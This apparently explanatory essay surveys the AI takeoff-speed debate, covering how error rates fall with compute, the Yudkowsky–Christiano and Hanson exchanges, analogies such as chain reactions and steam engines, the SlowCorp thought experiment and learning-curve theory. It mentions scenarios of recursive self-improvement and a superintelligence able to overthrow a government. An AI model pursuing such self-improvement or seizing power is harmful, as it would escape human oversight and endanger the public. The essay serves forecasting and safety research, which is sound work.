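# Fast or slow error decline: how researchers disagree about AI takeoff and how the disagreement is tested

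## What is disputed and the terms it is put in

AI takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Researchers have argued for decades about how long this transition would take, with estimates ranging from a few hours to several decades. Part of the disagreement is about how quickly an AI system's error rate falls as its developers give it more computing power and memory.

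Suppose a developer gives ten times the hardware to a system that does research about as well as a good human scientist. If mistakes fall steeply as resources increase, the system will hardly ever err, and the developer will get past human level in about the time it takes to rent the machines. If mistakes fall gently, the system will be only slightly more reliable, and any dramatic improvement will require years of construction or better methods.

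The speed of takeoff affects how much time people would have to react. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, points out that a slow takeoff would make the danger obvious early and leave time to test systems slightly below human level. A fast takeoff would give little warning, so safety methods would have to be ready beforehand, and whoever built the first system to take off might control what followed.

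### Error rate, compute and memory

The error rate is the share of attempts, steps or predictions that a system gets wrong on a given set of tasks. A model that misses 10 questions in 100 on a chemistry exam has an error rate of 10% on that exam, but it may do far worse at running a laboratory. People who train language models, which learn by predicting the next word of a text, mostly track the loss instead. The loss is a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the word that actually came next. Loss and error rate usually fall together, but a given drop in loss does not produce a fixed drop in wrong answers.

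Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. According to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 4 × 10²¹ operations to train, GPT-3 about 3 × 10²³ and GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵. Each model therefore needed roughly 70 times as much training compute as the one before. Developers also use compute for experiments and for running finished models.

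Memory means the information a system can store and use. This is mainly its parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training that store what it has learned, and the text it can process at one time.

Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so researchers often speak of effective compute, which the slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* define as compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Forethought cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that training compute grew about fourfold a year, while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. By these estimates, effective compute grew about twelvefold a year.

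### Two shapes of decline

Let E₀ be the error rate at the present level of resources, R₀. Under a power law, the error rate at some larger level R is

E = E₀ × (R / R₀)^(−a)

where a is the scaling exponent, the number that fixes how steeply error falls. Multiplying resources by a fixed factor always multiplies the error by the same fixed factor. Under exponential decline the relation is

E = E₀ × 2^(−(R − R₀) / h)

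where h is the extra amount of resources that halves the error. The difference lies in what each further halving costs. Exponential decline asks for the same amount again. A power law asks for the same multiple again, which soon becomes an enormous amount.

If a system with a 10% error rate gets ten times the resources, its error falls to 8.9% with an exponent of 0.05 and to 3.2% with an exponent of 0.5. If the error instead halves each time resources grow by the starting amount, the same tenfold increase adds nine of those amounts and halves the error nine times, to 0.02%.

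| How error falls | Error after a tenfold increase | Resources needed to halve the error | Resources needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, exponent 0.05 | 8.9% | about 1,000,000 times the start | 10²⁰ times the start |
| Power law, exponent 0.5 | 3.2% | 4 times the start | 100 times the start |
| Exponential, halving per added unit | 0.02% | 2 times the start | about 4.3 times the start |

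Some mistakes remain however large the system grows, because the exam's answer key has a misprint or the next word of a text was a matter of chance. Researchers call this the irreducible error and add it to the formula as a constant. If 2 of the 10 percentage points are irreducible, the tenfold increase with exponent 0.5 leaves an error of 4.5%, and exponential decline stalls just above 2%.

The smallest exponent in the table is close to the value of about 0.05 that OpenAI researchers found in 2020 for how language models' loss falls with compute. Forethought describes this as extreme diminishing returns.

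Yet the same record looks much better when plotted against time. If effective compute grows twelvefold every year and the exponent is 0.05, a 10% error falls to 8.8% after one year and to 5% after about five and a half. The error shrinks by the same proportion each year, so a power law in resources produces exponential decline in time. People who talk of "exponential progress" and people who talk of "diminishing returns" may therefore be describing the same curve. Anything that makes effective compute grow faster, such as AI systems that improve AI algorithms, also speeds up the yearly decline, even if the exponent never changes.

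### Three questions inside one dispute

Arguments about takeoff tend to run together three questions that can have quite different answers:

- How fast does the error rate fall as resources grow?
- How much more can a system do once its error rate is lower?
- How far does that added ability speed up AI research itself?

The two formulas describe only how fast errors decline. The value of a lower error rate depends on the task. A drop from 10% to 8.9% may go unnoticed in a chatbot but matter a good deal in a job where one mistake ruins a thousand steps of work. Alexander gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 results in a minor paper about a benchmark, while the rise from 66 to 200, at the same rate, changes society completely. Forethought also allows that real-world effects may grow much faster with resources than the technical measures do.

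The effect on AI research matters most for the extreme scenarios, because it feeds back into the resources. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and that workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as a speed-up that packs years of AI progress into months or less. When the loop runs through software alone, on a fixed stock of chips, it is usually called a software intelligence explosion.

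Two people can agree entirely about error decline and still disagree about takeoff. Ana and Ben both accept an exponent of 0.05, so both expect ten doublings of effective compute to cut a 10% error rate to 7.1%. Both also expect the next doubling, from software improvements alone, to take six months. Ana thinks better AI will make each later doubling take 30% less time than the one before, while Ben thinks good ideas will become harder to find, so each doubling will take 30% longer. Ana's ten doublings would then take about 19 months, and Ben's would take 21 years. Even if they agreed on the timing, they could still disagree about whether a system with a 7.1% error rate is a marginal improvement or a different kind of system.

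Estimates based on real data are compatible with both of them. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models AI research with two kinds of progress: capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the research output per unit of compute on tasks already automated. A software intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough, since neither can substitute for the other. When run on data about recent AI progress, with the uncertainty in that data included, the model produced an explosion in 49% of simulations. It leaves out possible shortages of compute for training and experiments.

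### Fast and slow takeoff

Researchers measure the speed of takeoff in different ways. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measured it by the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in virtually every domain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Bostrom's scale a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades to centuries. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic test instead, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now grows just under 3% a year, doubling about every 25 years, so even the four-year doubling in a slow takeoff would require growth of about 19% a year.

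These measures can give different results for the same events, for instance if a laboratory's systems improve enormously before anyone outside can use them. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, finds "human-level" and "superintelligence" too vague to date, and prefers to ask about physical technology. Once AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, how many years of progress at the old pace would those fields make in each calendar year? Cotra suspects that many people who expect human-level AI soon, but worry little about catastrophe, assume the number is small.

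On the fast view, the passage takes between hours and a few years, because extra compute and the AI's own research contributions compound. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, defended this position against the economist Robin Hanson in 2008 and against Christiano in 2021. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks there is a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will yield AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, think an explosion is possible but call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed.

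*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) splits the fast view into claims of imminent self-improvement, imminent superintelligence and imminent transformation of the world. A person may accept one of these claims and doubt the next.

The slow view comes in milder and stronger forms. Christiano holds a mild one, in which AI will change the world a great deal before it becomes superintelligent, since a system that is mediocre at improving AI will come before one that is superb at it. Hanson expected something more like the Industrial Revolution, spread over decades. Others think lasting bottlenecks might put a decade or more between AI that can fully automate research and AI that is truly superintelligent, because ideas get harder to find or because hardware and data run short. Sarma and colleagues treat this as a separate position. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*,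 Naam (2026) is sceptical of self-improvement. The researcher Ege Erdil, Kokotajlo's opponent in the debate that Patel hosted, gives the same explosion about a 20% chance of happening before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

"Slow" is often a misleading label. Christiano's slow takeoff could be over in a few years, which is moderate on Bostrom's scale. In *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* (2024), the blogger Raemon complains that the word has come to mean "smooth", and suspects that a smooth takeoff would on average finish at an earlier date, because AI would start contributing to AI research earlier. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano, the best-known defender of slow takeoff, now sees a 1 in 3 chance, if nobody slows down, of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year.

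### Why the record has not settled it

The dispute is about AI systems more capable than any that exist. Nobody has yet observed an AI run the whole research loop without people. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures, which show that AI systems did 1% of the company's research and development work on their own, with only broad human oversight, in March 2026 and 26% by August. But they judge that the productivity gains are still too small to set off an explosion. World output has not yet doubled within four years, or within one, so Christiano's economic test cannot yet be applied.

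Both views are also consistent with what has happened so far. Christiano predicts steady improvement on benchmarks, and Yudkowsky replies that progress can look steady on a suitably chosen graph even if what AI can do to the world changes suddenly. Rising automation of AI research could be the start of a feedback loop, but Sarma and colleagues point out that it could equally be the extra effort now needed to keep progress at its old pace.

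Early differences can be small, as with Ana and Ben, who still agree after the first six months. Ana expects the second doubling to take about four months and Ben about eight, so an observer would have to measure software progress to within a few months to tell who was right. Present measurements are much less precise. Tadepalli reports that published estimates of how fast AI efficiency improves differ by a factor of ten, and calculates that knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Small errors matter because slight differences in acceleration can shift the forecast dates dramatically, as Mowshowitz (2026) warns in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Much of the data that would help, such as internal productivity figures and records of who or what wrote the code, belongs to the AI companies.

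## Arguments and analogies for fast and slow gains

Without direct observations, people have argued about takeoff largely by analogy. They compare AI with the evolution of the human brain, the first aeroplane, the atomic bomb, Albert Einstein and imaginary companies. The two camps often draw opposite lessons from the same example.

### The 2008 debate and returns on cognitive reinvestment

The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965, and Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over it in late 2008. Yudkowsky thought one project might discover how intelligence works in general and quickly get far ahead of everyone else. Hanson thought ability would build up piece by piece in many specialised systems, with rival developers close behind the leader. By 2021 Yudkowsky believed that AlphaGo and GPT-3 had refuted Hanson, and said that events had differed from Hanson's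 view even more than Yudkowsky himself had predicted.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence explosion microeconomics*, proposed that the key issue was the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much ability an AI gains by spending some of its ability on improving itself. If each improvement makes possible another that is half as large, the improvements add up to twice the first one, but if each makes possible another that is 10% larger, the total grows without limit. A fast takeoff also requires the AI to make large gains using hardware that it already has or can rent at short notice, since new chip factories take years to build.

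Yudkowsky looked for evidence about these returns in the growing brains of human ancestors. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so natural selection favours a bigger brain only when the extra tissue increases surviving offspring enough to outweigh the energy it uses. If brains kept growing, the reproductive benefit of extra tissue must have kept rising, presumably because the wiring had improved. So the fossil record is evidence that better algorithms raise the value of extra hardware. Yudkowsky thought it was a mistake to treat the record as a scaling law relating brain size to intelligence, because it does not show how much intelligence a given amount of hardware produces.

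### The leap from apes to humans

Human evolution came up again when Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed an essay in which Christiano had defended slow takeoff. Christiano argued that a slightly worse AI will come before any incredibly intelligent one and will affect the world almost as much. Yudkowsky answered that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain technology of humans but far less than 10% of the impact. He added that evolution shaped human brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, yet the same brains could also build nuclear power plants.

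Christiano replied that evolution selects for offspring, not for usefulness, and that abilities can change abruptly when nothing is selecting for them. AI developers aim directly at usefulness, so he argued that they will exploit weak versions of a useful ability as soon as they can, and usefulness will climb steadily. Yudkowsky thought this missed the point. Natural selection can add only a few genes at a time, so in his view some small design change exists that brings many abilities at once. AI developers could come across such a change too, whatever they are aiming at.

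Yudkowsky's answer depends on how humans came to differ from apes, a question he discussed with Christiano and Cotra a few days later. Yudkowsky argued that brain size alone cannot explain human intelligence. Elephants have brains three to four times as heavy as ours, and large dinosaurs could have carried extra brain tissue at a smaller share of their energy budget. Neither became intelligent, so he concluded that human ancestors must have had better algorithms. Christiano thought that humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in brain size and number of neurons. He argued that elephants use much of their brain to operate a large body, and that birds are clever with tiny brains, so evolution does not take every available route to intelligence. Brain growth has also been speeding up among primates and birds, which suggested to him that whatever made it worthwhile arose long before humans. He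 expected that elephants would have become smart within about 100 million years if humans had not done so first.

As a check, Christiano compared the intelligence of people with larger and smaller brains and extended the trend down to a brain the size of a chimpanzee's. This predicted an IQ of around 40, about four standard deviations below the human average, which he thought was roughly right for a chimpanzee. Yudkowsky objected that most people with an IQ of 40 have damaged brains rather than small ones.

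The forecaster Ajeya Cotra then pointed out that Yudkowsky had argued that algorithms improved between dinosaurs and humans, but had not argued that they improved between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky agreed that his argument did not require a major innovation that late, though he still expected many smaller changes to brain circuitry. This weakens the example considerably, because if our common ancestor with chimpanzees already had most of the important wiring, the final step was largely more of the same, which is how Christiano expects AI to develop.

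### When AI overtakes its developers

Christiano also had an argument that does not depend on biology. He argued that AI systems get better at AI research gradually. At first they are too slow on their own to be worth using, and they take over the research when they become about as fast as people. Progress driven by AI must then start at roughly the old human pace, because if it were much faster, AI would have taken over earlier. Christiano asked why AI would overtake people only once it could double its capability in 10 seconds, when it could already have done so once a doubling took a year.

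Christiano estimated that human researchers double efficiency about once a year. In the most extreme fast takeoff that seemed plausible to him, AI takes over and each doubling then takes half as long as the last, starting with six months, then three. The total never exceeds 12 months, so ten doublings, or a thousandfold gain, fit inside a year. This scenario assumes that AI simply replaces human researchers, but Christiano expected people and AI working together to be faster than either alone, so progress would speed up sooner.

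Christiano considered how long an AI system would need to improve itself into a superintelligence without help, and guessed that this time halves every year. An AI that needs two years would then appear about 13 years before one that needs two hours, and would have become a superintelligence long before the faster one existed.

Yudkowsky did not believe in this graph and doubted that GPT-3 would ever improve itself into a superintelligence, even with a billion times longer to think. Cotra suggested that both men expect the time an AI would need to do this to drop from infinity to some finite number when AI crosses a threshold. Yudkowsky expects that number to be small from the start, while Christiano expects it to start large and then shrink. Christiano agreed that this was probably their main disagreement.

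The overtaking argument therefore works only if AI becomes a slow researcher before it becomes a fast one. If an essential part is missing until late, AI could go from making no progress on its own to outpacing everybody. Christiano accepted that obstacles outside the technology could have a similar effect. If people were at first unwilling or unable to use AI for AI research, and that later changed, a hard takeoff would be very likely.

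### Reactors, boiling water and steam engines

Yudkowsky's favourite illustration of a threshold was the nuclear chain reaction. A reactor's multiplication factor is the average number of new fissions that each fission sets off, and a small difference in it can determine whether the reaction shrinks or grows. Over 10,000 generations, a reaction with a factor of 0.999 shrinks to about one 22,000th of its original size, while one with a factor of 1.001 grows about 22,000-fold.

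However, a reaction with a factor of 1.001 needs nearly 700 generations to double. This is still quick in a reactor, where a generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second. If one round of AI self-improvement took a month, doubling at the same factor would take 58 years. The analogy gives a good reason to expect a threshold, but the speed just beyond it depends on the size of the gain per round and the length of each round, both of which are in dispute.

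Some readers of the exchange felt that the two men were talking past each other, since a continuous process can still change phase. When a pan of water is heated steadily, its temperature climbs to boiling point and then stays there while the water turns to steam. One reader suggested a simple model in which people improve AI at a constant rate h, and AI adds to this in proportion to its own quality Q:

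dQ/dt = h + rQ

Here r measures how well the AI turns its quality into further improvement. If Q starts at zero, the solution is

Q = (h / r) × (e^(rt) − 1)

If people add 1 unit of quality a year and r is 0.1, quality reaches about 1 after one year, 17 after ten, 64 after twenty and 536 after forty, when people alone would have reached 40. The curve is almost straight at first and gradually becomes exponential, without a jump. The AI's contribution equals the human one when Q is 10, after about seven years, and progress is then twice as fast as it would be with people alone. Christiano noted that this was what he had claimed. But he thought the model understated growth after this crossover, where he expected each doubling to come sooner than the last, which is faster than exponential growth.

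Another reader illustrated Yudkowsky's view with a locomotive that is missing a valve. Without the valve, it goes only as fast as people can push it, perhaps 1 km/h. Once somebody fits the valve, it accelerates to 100 km/h without ever travelling steadily at 20. By analogy, 95% of a general AI would have none of the complete system's power, rather than 95% of it.

The reply was that steam engines did not develop this way. The builders of early engines lacked key insights, yet the engines still ran, though slowly and wastefully. They pumped water, and it took a long time before an engine could move its own weight. Thomas Savery, Thomas Newcomen and James Watt each made engines much more efficient, and the industrial revolution they powered was spread over generations. We learn little about earlier machines by taking a part out of a finished one. Somebody answered on Yudkowsky's behalf that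 the first general AI could be pathetic beside later ones and still have an enormous effect. The first atomic bombs were crude, but nuclear physics determined how much damage they did.

The question is then how often important technologies arrive as suddenly as the atomic bomb did. Christiano expected AI to be like computers, aeroplanes, trains or solar panels, which started small and mattered more as an industry grew around them. The Wright brothers' aeroplane had to get much better before it was important, so few people were working on it. Christiano granted that the atomic bomb was closer to a sudden leap than almost anything else. But it took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country that accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending, and it would have needed a few more years to become clearly better value than conventional weapons.

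Yudkowsky offered Bitcoin as another case, since no earlier currency had 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He also mentioned DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. Christiano estimated that its successor AlphaZero was about ten years ahead of the trend in Go, but attributed this to how little anybody had previously spent on the game. One defender of the continuous view stated it more precisely as the claim that a measure improves fairly steadily when people put a lot of effort into improving it. Sputnik may be an exception, because it was a big jump in how far a country could deliver a payload when governments were trying hard to increase that distance. Such exceptions seem rare, and AI now gets at least as much effort as any of these technologies did.

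### How many small models is a large one worth?

In 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman published an essay about whether AI could defeat people at long-range strategy. They expected AI to surpass people in much of science and engineering, but doubted that extra intelligence would help much with plans that take years. Many real systems are chaotic, so beyond a certain horizon even a brilliant forecaster does no better than a simple rule. They noted that company bosses and political leaders do not generally come from the top 0.1% in cognitive ability.

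Critics replied that the person who gets a job with several requirements is rarely the best at any one of them, so intelligence could still be a large advantage. They also argued that differences among people reveal little about a mind far outside the human range. Barak and Edelman had said that intelligence is of limited use for talking a dog out of a bone. One critic pointed out that people are much better at this than other dogs are.

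The discussion that followed made the disagreement more precise. Barak wrote that, to a first approximation, the power of AI systems grows with the logarithm of their number of parameters. This growth is very slow, since going from 100 billion to 200 billion parameters raises the logarithm by less than 3%.

Christiano was not sure what "power" meant here, and suggested measuring it by how many models with M parameters would be as useful as N models with 2M parameters each. If that number is kN, Christiano guessed that k is usually more than four, so a scientific community of 250 million larger models would get more done than a billion models half the size.

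Barak calculated that a model twice the size is a better use of compute only if it is worth more than four of the smaller models. The compute for each step is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, M. Under the usual rule for efficient training, the number of steps should also grow in proportion to M. The total compute for one model therefore grows with M², so doubling the model's size quadruples the compute it needs.

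A tenfold increase in compute per model makes the model about 3.2 times larger. If k stays the same at every scale, the larger model is worth 10^(log₂k / 2) copies of the original.

| Value of k | Worth of a model with ten times the compute, in copies of the original |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 10 |
| 5 | 14.5 |
| 8 | 31.6 |

The break-even point also depends on what the developer is paying for. A company that trains a model once and runs many copies spreads the training cost over all of them. Running a model twice the size for the same number of steps costs only twice as much, so the break-even value of k for running costs alone is two.

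Barak explained that the logarithm came from graphs of test scores. On a large collection of language tests, accuracy tends to rise steadily with the logarithm of model size. Once scores get close to perfect, the remaining error falls more like a power law. Christiano argued that the scale on the graph can hide the gains. Each improvement in computer chips takes exponentially more effort than the last, so progress in chips can also look logarithmic. Yet by Christiano's estimate, doubling the years of work makes computers more than ten times as efficient.

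Barak could be right about the test scores while Christiano is right about k, because a small rise in accuracy may be worth many extra copies of a model. Christiano gave no measurements to support the guess about k, but k could be measured, and most arguments about takeoff don't include a measurable number.

### Einstein and the human range

Differences between people have also been used as evidence for fast gains. *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* uses the example of Einstein in 1905. While working full-time at the Swiss patent office, he proposed that light comes in quanta, explained Brownian motion, introduced special relativity and derived E = mc². His brain was much like other physicists' brains, and he had not had three times as much training. Small differences between brains therefore seem to produce huge differences in achievement near the top of the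 human range. An AI that had been improving slowly might improve suddenly when it reached that level, even if it wasn't working on its own design.

One reply is that evolution did not select people for skill at theoretical physics. Ordinary brains may therefore be poorly adjusted for it, so a small change could help a great deal. AI companies already adjust their models for abstract reasoning, so they should have fewer easy gains left to find. Another argument is that the easiest discoveries may already have been made. Many very clever people have worked since 1905 without making comparable discoveries, so perhaps the same ability would achieve much less today. Others doubted this, because a breakthrough may depend on creativity and a taste for unfashionable ideas, which could be rarer than a high IQ.

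The most damaging reply is that Einstein's achievements show how he compared with other people rather than how steeply ability rises. Someone only slightly better than everyone else reaches the important discoveries first, which explains his record without any sudden change in ability near genius level. But an AI slightly better than every human scientist would also reach them first, so the reply is not entirely reassuring.

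Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, roughly estimates that ten times more effective compute currently moves a language model up by about one standard deviation of human performance, and that a human brain ten times larger might gain about four. He can imagine AI systems near human level gaining four to six standard deviations per tenfold increase in effective compute. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, an AI improving at the present rate would take about four and a half years to go from the level of an average person to five standard deviations above it. At five standard deviations per tenfold increase, it would take about 11 months.

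### A new kind of AI

All these arguments depend on AI continuing to improve along roughly its present path. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argued instead in 2025 that language models will never become superintelligent, and that somebody will eventually discover a different learning algorithm, closer to the one in the human cortex, the brain's outer layer. He thinks such a system could go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in two years at most, and possibly within a single training run.

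The main evidence is the brain, whose cortex consists of about 100 million similar units built from instructions that fit into a small genome. Humans invented farming, science and rockets without any change to this design. No existing theory of the cortex is good enough to produce a simulation with the same abilities, so at least one very powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered. Byrnes guesses that it could reach human level on something like a single gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the compute used to train language models in 2022.

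Byrnes also expects that getting from the first impressive system to superintelligence will take very little work, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years, while the scenario *AI 2027* assumes millions. Language models become useful early because they imitate human writing, but Byrnes thinks this also limits how far they can go. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, so by the time it could do anything impressive, it would have overcome most of the difficulties. Similarly, it was hard to get AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, to the level of a skilled human player, but getting it far beyond that level took little extra work.

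A natural objection, in Christiano's style, is that developers would compensate for the system's weaknesses early by running it faster, making it larger and copying it, so it would be useful but limited for a long time. Byrnes answers that this requires a weakness that takes years to fix but still leaves the system impressive, and he cannot think of one.

The hardware estimate looks doubtful. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and storing each in a single byte would take thousands of times more memory than a gaming card has. Several rival designs have also matched the transformer, the standard architecture for language models, without doing much better. This could mean that they all face a limit that a new design would face too, but it could equally be a limit of the general approach, as Byrnes would expect.

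Byrnes concedes that very profitable ideas rarely go undiscovered for years after they become feasible, but he gives a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin. He does not expect existing AI to discover the new algorithm by itself, because he thinks language models will remain a research aid like a search engine.

Greenblatt disagrees with Byrnes mostly about the odds. He gives about a 3% chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips will go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group gets there. He thinks a less extreme surprise is more likely, with a 10% chance that a sudden advance worth at least two years of ordinary progress will come before AI can fully automate AI research, and a 20% chance that one will come before advanced superintelligence. If general AI arrives before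 2035, he gives about a 65% chance that language models will have been the main route.

Greenblatt argues from general patterns. Poor versions of a technology usually come before good ones, and people tend to achieve something first with a lot of compute and only later with a little. These patterns justify a low probability for Byrnes's scenario but don't rule it out, and Greenblatt describes the 3% as unstable.

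### Running an intuition backwards

Many people doubt that automated researchers would speed up AI progress much, because there would be no more chips for experiments than before. Greenblatt and Lifland test this doubt in reverse in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. They imagine three AI companies with the same total compute but very different staff.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
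|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a leading AI company | Similar to leading AI companies today | As good as the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is an imagined company whose AI researchers think 50 times faster than people, so they do 50 years of work in one. Greenblatt expects NormalCorp to need a tenth of its year or less to match SlowCorp's whole output. If slower, fewer and weaker researchers hold a company back that much, then faster, more numerous and better ones should help by a similar amount. He concludes that AutomatedCorp should progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is 20. Anyone who expects only a small speed-up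 should also expect SlowCorp to do nearly as well as NormalCorp, but few people expect that.

The two steps are not perfectly symmetrical. Large teams waste more effort on coordination, so Greenblatt and Lifland cut the staff only fivefold in the smaller company but raise it fiftyfold in the larger one. They assume that the value of extra staff rises with the 0.7th power of their number in the smaller company and the 0.3rd power in the larger one, which makes both changes worth a factor of about three. People may also find it unusually hard to get anything done in a period as short as a week.

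A more serious worry is that researchers and compute may need each other, as wheat needs both land and water. Taking away most of the water ruins the harvest, but a hundred times more water barely improves it. Greenblatt and Lifland reply by imagining aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people but have just as much compute. To them, an ordinary human laboratory would look like AutomatedCorp. Unless we have reason to think that human researchers happen to think at exactly the speed where further gains run out, we should expect roughly as much gain from AutomatedCorp as the aliens would expect from a human laboratory.

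The strongest criticism in the comments on *Slow corporations* is that AI research has adapted to the staff and compute it has. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for every researcher and too little time to complete a normal training run, so its failure is unsurprising. A fair comparison would need a SlowCorp from a world where research had always worked under those conditions, and hardly anyone has reliable intuitions about such a world. Other commenters argued that the scarce resource would be experiments close to full scale, because some ideas that help small models harm large ones. Greenblatt suggested that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller final model, which would give up roughly four years of algorithmic progress.

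These objections make the factor of 20 hard to rely on. The thought experiment is still a useful consistency check, because a sceptic has to explain why present-day researchers are close to the point where extra speed and numbers stop helping. Even a large initial speed-up could fade, depending on the returns to research.

### Which arguments yield predictions

Christiano repeatedly complained that Yudkowsky claimed past events as wins for his view without predicting what would happen next. Christiano expected annual income from Codex, OpenAI's early programming assistant, to start below $10 million and then double each year. Yudkowsky said he would not be very surprised by either five years of stagnation or a massive leap within two years. He defended this as honest ignorance about a disorderly future. But if his view fits almost any outcome, the actual outcome can't do much to support it.

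The two did disagree in advance about investment. Christiano expected spending on AI research and hardware to reach trillions of dollars before takeoff, with revenues to match, and Yudkowsky said that this was "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Greenblatt takes the surge in investment since then as evidence for a slower takeoff, with a likelihood ratio of about 2 to 1, meaning that the surge was about twice as probable on the slow view as on the fast one. This evidence would lower a 50% probability for the fast view to 33%, and a 90% probability to 82%.

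Yudkowsky did say that it would support his reading of human evolution if GPT-style systems stopped improving with size and needed a new architecture. Byrnes went further and predicted that language models will never found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. The locomotive and Einstein analogies don't come with a comparable prediction. Whatever happens, those who expect fast gains can say that AI still lacks a crucial part, like the locomotive's valve, and those who expect slow gains can say that a weaker system came first.

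Christiano bases his predictions mostly on extending trends, which he considers the most reliable method of forecasting. Yudkowsky replied with the example of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 correctly predicted how computing power would grow but, in Yudkowsky's view, was wrong about nearly everything he inferred from it. The Phillips curve, a fitted relation between inflation and unemployment, is a similar example from economics. Economists relied on it for years, although the curve alone gave no sign that it would break down. In the late 1960s Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps each worked out why the relation held and when it would fail, and it broke down in the recession of 1973 to 1975.

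## How error falls with resources in theory and experiment

Extending a trend is safer when we know what produces it. Since the 1970s, mathematicians have studied how a learner's errors fall as it sees more examples, and for about a decade researchers have measured how the errors of large neural networks fall with data, size and compute. In theory, the decline can be anything from very fast to extremely slow. In language models it has mostly been slow, but how slow depends on which part of the error you count.

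### What learning theory allows

In learning theory, the resource is usually the number of examples rather than compute. A learner sees n labelled examples, such as emails marked as spam or not spam, picks a rule that fits them, and applies the rule to new examples from the same source. A learning curve plots the rule's error rate on these new examples against n.

Two common rates at which error falls are 1/n and 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. These are power laws with exponents of 1 and 0.5. Halving the error takes twice as many examples at the first rate and four times as many at the second.

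The difference comes mostly from noise. If one of the available rules never makes a mistake, the learner can eliminate any other rule after a single error. A rule that errs 1% of the time has a 37% chance of making no errors on 100 examples, but a 0.004% chance on 1,000. After n examples, most of the remaining rules have error rates not far above 1/n. If the labels are noisy, even the best rule makes mistakes, so the learner has to compare average error rates. With 10,000 examples it can measure an error rate near 50% to within about half a percentage point. Ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many examples, so the error above the unavoidable minimum falls as 1/√n.

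Both rates are worst-case guarantees. For each number of examples, the classical theory assumes the least helpful data source possible, which may differ from one number to the next. A real developer keeps collecting data from one source. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues therefore fixed the source first in *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) and asked how fast the error must eventually fall. They proved that every set of at least three candidate rules belongs to one of three cases.

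In the fastest case, error falls exponentially with the number of examples. This happens whenever the list of candidate rules is finite. If there are 1,000 candidates and every wrong one errs at least 10% of the time, the chance that any wrong rule fits all n examples is at most 1,000 × 0.9ⁿ. That is 2.7% after 100 examples and less than one in a million after 200.

In the middle case, error falls as 1/n. An example is estimating an alloy's melting point from n samples at random temperatures, each marked solid or liquid. The melting point lies between the hottest solid sample and the coolest liquid one, and the gap shrinks roughly as 1/n.

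In the slowest case, any rule might be the right one. The error still approaches zero, but at no guaranteed rate, because for any rate, however slow, some source of data makes the learner's error fall more slowly.

Bousquet and colleagues use a game to identify when error falls fastest. An opponent names an example, the learner guesses its label, and the opponent declares the guess wrong. The opponent may do this as long as some candidate rule fits all the answers so far. If no opponent can continue forever, error falls exponentially. In the alloy example, the opponent can always name a temperature inside the remaining gap, so the game never ends and 1/n is the best possible rate. A similar game with ever larger groups of examples separates the 1/n case from the slowest one.

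The theorem supports neither side of the takeoff dispute, because nobody knows which case describes a task like doing AI research. It does weaken any argument that learning in general must be fast or must be slow. It applies only where some rule can get arbitrarily close to perfect, and no rule can do that when predicting text. It also does not specify the constants, so an exponential decline that needs a billion examples for each halving of the error would look flat for a long time.

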